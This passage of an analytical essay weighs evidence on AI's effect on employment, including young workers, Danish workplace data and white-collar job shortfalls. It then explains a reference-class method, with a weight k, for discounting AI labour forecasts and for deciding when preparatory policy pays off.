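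There are also good reasons for doubt. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new version, adds that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the calculation. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

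### The Danish registers

Researchers can use Danish data to check whether the firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and journalism. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay, hours and occupation. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in outcomes for people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes for those that had not.

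They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of workers who used chatbots every day. Young workers in exposed occupations were faring worse in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut their employment of young people more than other workplaces did.

Chatbots had still changed the work. Where employers encouraged their use and provided tools and training, 28% of workers used them daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect the average.

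Both studies find that young workers in occupations exposed to AI are falling behind, but they draw different conclusions about AI's role. In Denmark, the decline was not steepest at workplaces that use AI, though one would expect it to be if AI were replacing junior staff. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause, at least up to the end of 2024.

The Danish comparison isn't conclusive, because it can miss some effects. A firm that expects AI to do junior work next year might stop hiring before it adopts anything. The groups also overlap, since about 40% of workers at workplaces with no chatbot initiatives had used the tools on the job. The Danish records stop 18 months before the American ones, so they can't show whether the newer systems changed anything. Repeating the Danish comparison with records for 2026 would do more to settle the question than another year of American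 payroll data that doesn't identify which firms use AI.

### The mix of jobs and the missing office workers

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, occupations exposed to it should make up a shrinking share of employment. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), which reposts their findings, the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI was in wide use. The researchers found no relation between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. The Budget Lab's later updates still show only modest effects, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

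This is consistent with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp fall in their hiring might barely change the overall mix.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a larger effect among office workers of all ages. The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had followed its 2005–2019 path, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment had fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Like the payroll researchers, the institute attributed the gap to people "not being hired in the first place".

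Most of the 1.5 million jobs never existed, so the figure depends on the baseline, which assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its pre-pandemic pace. Extending past trends has often misled forecasters. The fall of 700,000 is real, but April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release and followed a burst of pandemic hiring that firms later reversed. Irwin and Brown note that the researchers name that reversal and higher interest rates as possible causes. RAISE US also has an interest in the result. It is a non-profit that helps workers train for an AI economy and is backed by two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

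The report's figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. But advertisements are a weaker measure than payrolls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI makes it easier for employers to post jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

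### Layoffs and unemployment

Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI are a poor test of any of these forecasts. A company decides what reason to give, and "AI" may sound better to investors than weak sales. These counts also miss changes in hiring, where researchers have found the main change. Employers told the Federal Reserve that even modest uses of AI would let them leave some jobs unfilled or skip a year's intake of recruits.

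Unemployment is a more reliable measure. It was 4.1% in August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But it can miss the same people. A graduate who can't find office work and takes a restaurant job counts as employed, and one who stays at university and isn't looking for work doesn't count as unemployed.

### What the evidence can test so far

Amodei's forecast covers spring 2026 to 2030, so its outcome is still undecided. Unemployment would have to rise by about 1.5 percentage points a year to reach 10% by 2030. Entry-level jobs would have to fall by 13% a year to halve in five years at a steady rate. Between July 2025 and June 2026, employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by about 5% relative to their less exposed peers. That is well under half the required pace, even if AI caused all of it. However, Amodei did not predict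 a steady decline, and the losses could accelerate as AI systems improve.

So far the evidence fits Goldman's forecast, but it would also fit the early stages of Amodei's. A stable unemployment rate in 2026 can rule out only the fastest version of mass displacement. BLS's projections have nine years left to run. BLS expects 926,700 more jobs in professional, scientific and technical services by 2035, which will probably be much too high if white-collar employment keeps falling as it has since 2023.

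Exposure estimates have had mixed success in predicting which jobs would suffer. They matched the occupations where young Americans fared worse, but they were unrelated to employment in the Yale and Brookings study. Current employment data can't test Acemoglu's productivity forecast or the AI Futures Project's claims about AI researchers. The AI Futures Project's forecasts fall due first, at the end of 2027, but a panel will need access to the companies' systems to score them.

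## Deciding how much weight an AI labour forecast deserves

Most AI labour forecasts are for dates between 2027 and 2036, but students choose courses and governments set training budgets every year. They have to decide how much to trust a forecast long before anyone can score it.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes the usual mistake in forecasting, which is to concentrate on the details of a case and neglect how similar cases turned out. For example, an editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of those they have read will predict sales in the top 5%, although book sales are very hard to predict. The best estimate lies between that prediction and the average for books of the same type, and is closer to the average when sales are less predictable.

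Planners have used the same idea. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that the American Planning Association endorsed "reference class forecasting" in 2005, after a study of inaccurate demand forecasts for public works. A reference class is the set of past cases from which one judges a new case. Adapted to AI and work, the procedure has six steps:

1. Identify the kind of claim.
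2. Look up how earlier claims of that kind fared.
3. Set a naive baseline, such as the current level or trend.
4. Move from the baseline towards the forecast by a fraction, k.
5. Widen the range around the result.
6. Write down what observation would change k.

Kahneman and Tversky offered their own version as a suggestion and had not tested it systematically, so the results are rough guides.

### Which claims the procedure can handle

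An exposure estimate contains no forecast, so it can be excluded at the start. A target shows what a government wants, so treating it as a forecast requires separate evidence that someone expects to reach it.

Readers need to weight a conditional forecast by the chance that its condition will hold. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, which the economists gave a 14% chance on average, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The median forecast of American unemployment in 2030 was 5% under slow or moderate progress and 6% under rapid progress. Weighting these forecasts by the chance of each scenario gives 0.86 × 5 + 0.14 × 6, or about 5.1%.

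The survey ended in February 2026, and someone impressed by AI's progress since then might raise the 14% to 50%. That would bring the result only to 5.5%, because these economists expect fairly low unemployment even with extremely capable AI.

It also helps to check whether the forecaster still holds the view. Amodei warned in 2025 of 10–20% unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Amodei has since argued that if AI did 90% of a job, people would all work on the remaining 10%. That sounds less alarming, but it gives no new unemployment figures, so a scorer should still score the original forecast.

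### The formula and the meaning of k

**Estimate = baseline + k × (forecast − baseline)**

The weight k runs from 0, which ignores the forecast, to 1, which accepts it in full. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor predicts that a book will sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, which gives a rough k of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. This formula gives 0 for someone guessing and 1 for someone who is always right. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

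Few labour forecasters have a record long enough for this calculation, but a reader can use the achieved share of a past forecast instead. If the baseline is the starting level, the achieved share equals the k that would have made that forecast correct. For example, if a forecaster predicted 100,000 new jobs and 40,000 appeared, the achieved share is 0.4, and a k of 0.4 would have given the right answer.

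The share of the forecast change that occurred no longer works as the forecast's weight, k, when the baseline is a trend. EU leaders expected growth of 3% a year, the late-1990s trend was 2.6%, and actual growth up to 2007 was 2.2%. The economy achieved 0.70 of the forecast expansion, but the correct k was (2.2 − 2.6) / (3 − 2.6) = −1, because growth fell as far below the trend as leaders had expected it to rise above it. A weight of 0.70 would have given an estimate of 2.9%, which is less accurate than the trend alone.

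Averaging past achieved shares can also mislead, because it counts forecasts of small and large changes equally. If one forecast of a 2-point rise has an achieved share of 1.5 and another of an 8-point rise has a share of 0.25, their average is 0.88. The k that minimises the squared errors weights each share by the square of the forecast change, which gives (4 × 1.5 + 64 × 0.25) / 68, or 0.32. Anyone judging a forecast of a large change should therefore look mainly at how earlier forecasts of large changes turned out.

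The European record suggests these starting values, which are judgements from a small number of cases:

| Kind of claim | How earlier claims fared | Starting k |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a technology that is already spreading | Often too low, sometimes too high | About 1 |
| Employment across the whole economy | Part of the change came, then a recession reversed some of it | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| A shortage of skilled workers | Much smaller than forecast, or absent | 0 to 0.4 |
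| Faster growth in output or productivity | Growth slowed | 0 to 0.25 |

Official occupational projections are often so close to the baseline that k hardly matters. BLS expects office support to fall from 11.0% to 10.2% of American jobs by 2035. A k of 0.5 would change the forecast to 10.6%, and that 0.4-point difference is much smaller than BLS's usual errors.

### Three worked examples

All the numbers in this table are illustrations.

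| Forecast | Baseline | Forecast value | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 10% | 5.5% | 7% | 10% |
| Share of firms using AI | 30% | 60% | 37.5% | 45% | 60% |
| Unfilled specialist jobs | 100,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |

**Unemployment.** The American labour force has about 167 million people, so a k of 0.25 implies about 2.5 million more unemployed, and a k of 1 implies 10 million. These estimates start from 4% unemployment, which is a figure from a good year. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects recessions and the business cycle to remain the main influence on unemployment. Starting from the economists' 5% instead would raise the estimated unemployment rates for the two lower values of k to 6.25% and 7.5%.

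The unemployment rate may also be the wrong thing to forecast, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 61.5% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2030 under slow progress and 59.3% under rapid progress, a difference of about 6 million people. Counting them as unemployed would raise the rapid scenario's rate from 6% to about 9%, close to the bottom of Amodei's range. Some of them would have retired or gone back to college by choice, but a forecast of 6% unemployment is still less reassuring than it looks.

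**Adoption.** In this example, 20% of firms use AI today, the trend would take the share to 30%, and a forecaster expects 60%. A k of about 1 is reasonable if "using AI" means that somebody at the firm uses it, but much too high if the forecast is that 60% of firms will reorganise their work around AI. European governments put services online long before many citizens completed transactions there, and firms were just as slow to reorganise around computers they had already bought.

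Suppose employers want 1 million specialists today and 900,000 are available, a skills shortage of 100,000. A forecaster expects demand to reach 1.6 million and supply 1.1 million, which would raise the shortage to 500,000. Applying a k of 0.5 to that increase gives a shortage of 300,000, which assumes that demand and supply both grow half as much as forecast.

It is safer to use separate values of k, the ratio of actual to forecast growth, for demand and supply. If demand grows half as much as forecast, to 1.3 million, and supply grows as forecast, to 1.1 million, the shortage is 200,000. If supply instead grows one and a half times as much as forecast, to 1.2 million, because people move in from other occupations, the shortage stays at 100,000. European forecasters underestimated supply in this way when they predicted vacancies for 2015.

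### Widening the range

When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the answer, they should be wrong 2% of the time. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people were typically wrong more than 25% of the time. Telling them to give wider ranges did little to help. Weather forecasters did much better, probably because they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon see the result. People who make ten-year employment forecasts don't get that practice.

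Experts give narrow ranges partly because they assume normal conditions, and afterwards regard a war or a depression as outside their responsibility. Another reason is that they start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it.

Kahneman and Tversky therefore recommend starting from the spread of outcomes in the reference class. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a new case is the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes. If the correlation is 0.4, the range for the new case is 92% as wide as the range for the class. For example, if 90% of past five-year changes in unemployment had fallen within a band 6 percentage points wide, the band for a new forecast by someone with that record would be 5.5 points wide.

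Most of the band's extra width belongs above the estimate, because unemployment of 5.5% could plausibly rise by 5 points but could hardly fall by as much.

### What should change k

A trigger needs a date and a threshold set before the data arrive, for the same reason that a scorer fixes a resolution rule in advance. It must also use a measure that would change if the forecast were coming true.

Layoffs don't pass that test while employers are cutting back mainly by hiring less. Lichtenberg reports that the four-week average of new American claims for unemployment benefit was 195,000 a week in early November 2026, a record low, although the year had begun with fears of mass AI layoffs. But hiring was weak, with 5.4 million hires in September.

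New graduates should be among the first to suffer when hiring slows. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in American survey data for June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

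That result is hard to reconcile with a strong AI effect, but it doesn't contradict the payroll data on young workers, because people who can't get work in exposed occupations may be finding other jobs. One disappointing series should therefore not be enough to raise k for a forecast of mass unemployment.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) updates its payroll figures every month, so a reader could set a rule for revising k. For example, the reader could raise k from 0.25 to 0.5 if the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations grows from 19% to 30% by the end of 2028 and their unemployment also rises, and lower it to 0.1 if the gap falls below 10%. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but choosing them early prevents the reader from treating every result as confirmation.

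The next recession would be a stronger test. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in good years, fell in recessions and did not recover afterwards. Across 25 occupations disrupted by past technologies, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

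If unemployment rises by 3 points, the same pattern would imply an extra fall of about 12% in the occupations that AI disrupts. A fall of that size would suggest that AI was acting much like earlier automation, whereas a fall of 30% would be good reason to raise k. Unemployment of 10% would not be enough reason by itself, since a severe financial crisis could cause that without AI.

Goldman doesn't expect a recession in 2027, so this test could be years away. A forecaster who says the job losses will come only with a recession should also say what they would conclude if a recession passed without those losses.

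### Whether the early 2000s are a fair comparison

The starting values for k are useful only if forecasts about AI resemble forecasts about the internet. There is a good case that they do, because both depend on how technology affects firms and how firms then change jobs. For AI to cause mass unemployment, the systems have to be capable enough, firms have to adopt them, those firms have to cut staff instead of producing more, and the displaced workers have to fail to find other work. If each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 24%. People tend to overestimate such combinations, as Kahneman and Tversky point out with the example of a building that will be finished on time only if nothing goes wrong.

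Experts also seem to disagree most about the later steps. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to show their effects. Europe's experience after 2000 is direct evidence on how long such effects take.

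Some causes of the delay have little to do with technology and would remain even if the next model were better. Lichtenberg describes an essay by the political writer Richard Hanania that lists eight reasons why a manager might keep employees whose work AI could do. They include wanting people to boss around, wanting someone to share the blame, and not wanting to feel like a bad person for cutting jobs.

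The incentives are similar too. Microsoft commissioned the forecast of a shortage of 1.6 million workers, and the European Commission repeated it in support of its policies. AI developers, consultancies and banks now supply many of the best-known figures on AI and work, which journalists and officials repeat.

Earlier fears about technology were also a poor guide to the labour market. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, lists waves of concern about personal computers in the early 1980s, offshoring in the early 2000s and robots in the 2010s. It finds no serious wave in the mid-to-late 1990s, when the internet was raising productivity growth and unemployment was low. The institute accepts that AI could be the exception, but attributes the poor wage growth of most workers since 1979 to their weak bargaining power.

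The argument against the comparison is that AI could take over new jobs as well as existing ones. Earlier ICT took over some tasks and left the rest to people, so displaced workers could move to other work. The economist Anton Korinek told Transformer that intelligent machines could also learn whatever new jobs the economy creates, and do them more efficiently than people, leaving workers with "nothing to switch to". People might still find niches, but competition from cheap AI could push their wages below what they can live on. If Korinek is right, no achieved share from the internet era can measure AI's effect on labour, because no technology of that era could learn new jobs by itself.

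Shrinking a new capability forecast towards the old trend could make it too low. Todd scored forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that most people had expected too little.

Adoption may be faster as well, since anyone with a phone or computer can open a chatbot, whereas households in 2000 often had to buy a computer and pay for a connection. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. But the survey measures individual use, so it is weak evidence of how many firms had reorganised, which was the slow part last time.

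Finally, the European programmes promised job gains, while many AI forecasts warn of losses. A government has an obvious motive to exaggerate the jobs its policy will create, but someone warning of job losses may not share that bias, so the same discount may not be appropriate. Old forecasts of automation and offshoring are a closer match. They also mostly overstated the losses, but the automation forecasts concerned machines that could do far less than today's AI.

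Economists have become less confident that the future will resemble the past. *The labor market impacts of technological change* (Autor, 2022) reviews four decades of research and finds that economists' traditional optimism about technology eroded as their understanding improved. But Autor declines to forecast a darker future, because that would treat the future as "a fate to be divined" when people can still shape it.

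On balance, the European record is a fair comparison for how quickly firms reorganise and how that affects employment, but a poor one for how fast AI will improve. It offers almost no evidence about Korinek's scenario.

A reader can include this doubt in k. Let q be the chance that the old reference class doesn't apply and the forecast deserves full weight. The combined value is then (1 − q) × k + q. With a k of 0.25 and a q of 0.2, the combined value is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the estimate for unemployment rises from 5.5% to 6.4%. This estimate is an average of two possible outcomes, one near 5.5% and a less likely one near 10%.

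Repeating the Danish workplace comparison with current data could help settle the dispute, but tracking what happens to people who leave exposed occupations would test Korinek's claim more directly. The old pattern still holds if they move into new kinds of work at similar pay, but not if employers give the new work to AI as well and employment fails to recover for years after a recession.

The survey by Karger and colleagues will provide another test in 2030. If AI has reached the survey's rapid scenario and unemployment is near 6%, with no unusual fall in the share of adults in the labour force, the comparison with earlier technologies will have held even for very capable AI. If AI falls well short of that scenario, low unemployment will be much weaker evidence for the comparison.

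### How much the sample can support

Few claims in the European record have clear scores. Many of the most interesting claims, including the forecasts for particular industries, remain undetermined, and they might not have scored like the rest.

The scored claims are not independent either. IDC's failed shortage forecast counts as one failure, however many documents repeated it, and several of the other forecasts depended on how fast the internet spread.

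By a standard formula, n forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of r carry as much information about the average error as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent forecasts. With 12 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 12 / 6.5, or fewer than two. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, but even a dozen well-scored European claims might be worth only a few independent ones.

One financial crisis also affected every target for 2010. In the 15 countries that set the employment target, the achieved share was 0.59 in 2008 and 0.38 in 2009. A reader who chose k from the 2008 figure would give employment forecasts about one and a half times as much weight as a reader who used the 2009 figure.

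Leaving out the crisis would be a mistake, though, because a ten-year forecast has a good chance of covering a recession. It is better to use both figures and see whether the decision changes. If a plan makes sense with a k of 0.6 but not with 0.4, the European record can't justify it, and the record certainly gives no basis for choosing between 0.25 and 0.3.

### Acting on a forecast one doubts

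A low k is a reason to expect a smaller change than forecast, but it may still be worth preparing for the full one. Because k is not a probability, an estimate of 5.5% unemployment doesn't mean there is a 25% chance of 10%. Anyone deciding whether to prepare has to estimate that chance separately.

In a hypothetical country, mass unemployment has a 15% chance of happening and would cost €100 billion. A €2 billion programme of training and income support would reduce that cost by 20%.

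| Choice | Cost without mass unemployment | Cost with mass unemployment | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €0 | €100 billion | €15 billion |
| Prepare | €2 billion | €82 billion | €14 billion |

Preparing is cheaper on average, even though there is an 85% chance that the country will not need the programme. The break-even probability is the programme's cost divided by the damage it would prevent, which is 2 / 20, or 10%, and the chance of needing the programme is 15%. A government that planned only for its central estimate of 5.5% unemployment would probably have rejected the programme.

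The economists in the survey made a similar distinction. They gave rapid progress only a 14% chance and expected unemployment to stay fairly low, yet 71.8% of them supported retraining for workers who lose jobs at high risk of automation. Far fewer supported expensive measures, with 37.4% in favour of a universal basic income and 13.7% in favour of a job guarantee. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the economists expected retraining to add about 2.76 million people to the labour force by 2030 if progress was rapid.

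There is some evidence that such help works. Karger and colleagues cite a study of an American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade. The programme shortened their unemployment by nearly four months on average, raised their total earnings by more than $18,000, and paid for itself once its effects on public budgets were included.

But those workers were moving into jobs that machines could not do. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that AI might be "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs" by learning new skills faster than displaced workers can. Retraining would then fail in the scenario that justified paying for it. If the programme in the example reduced the damage by only 5%, it would cost €2 billion and save an expected €0.75 billion. Income support would lose less of its value, because it doesn't depend on new jobs being available.

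Expected-cost reasoning is also easy to abuse. If someone claims the harm would be €10 trillion, a 0.1% chance of it is enough to justify the same programme. The estimate of the harm therefore needs as much scrutiny as the forecast, particularly when the estimate comes from whoever would run the programme.

Cheap measures that would help under several different outcomes are the easiest to defend. Berger doubts that AI will cause lasting mass unemployment but still expects many workers to go through costly changes of occupation. Support for people between jobs would therefore be useful even if the most alarming forecasts are wrong. Governments can also prepare in stages. For example, they could pass a law now that automatically extends unemployment benefits once unemployment exceeds 6%, and spend very little unless that happens.
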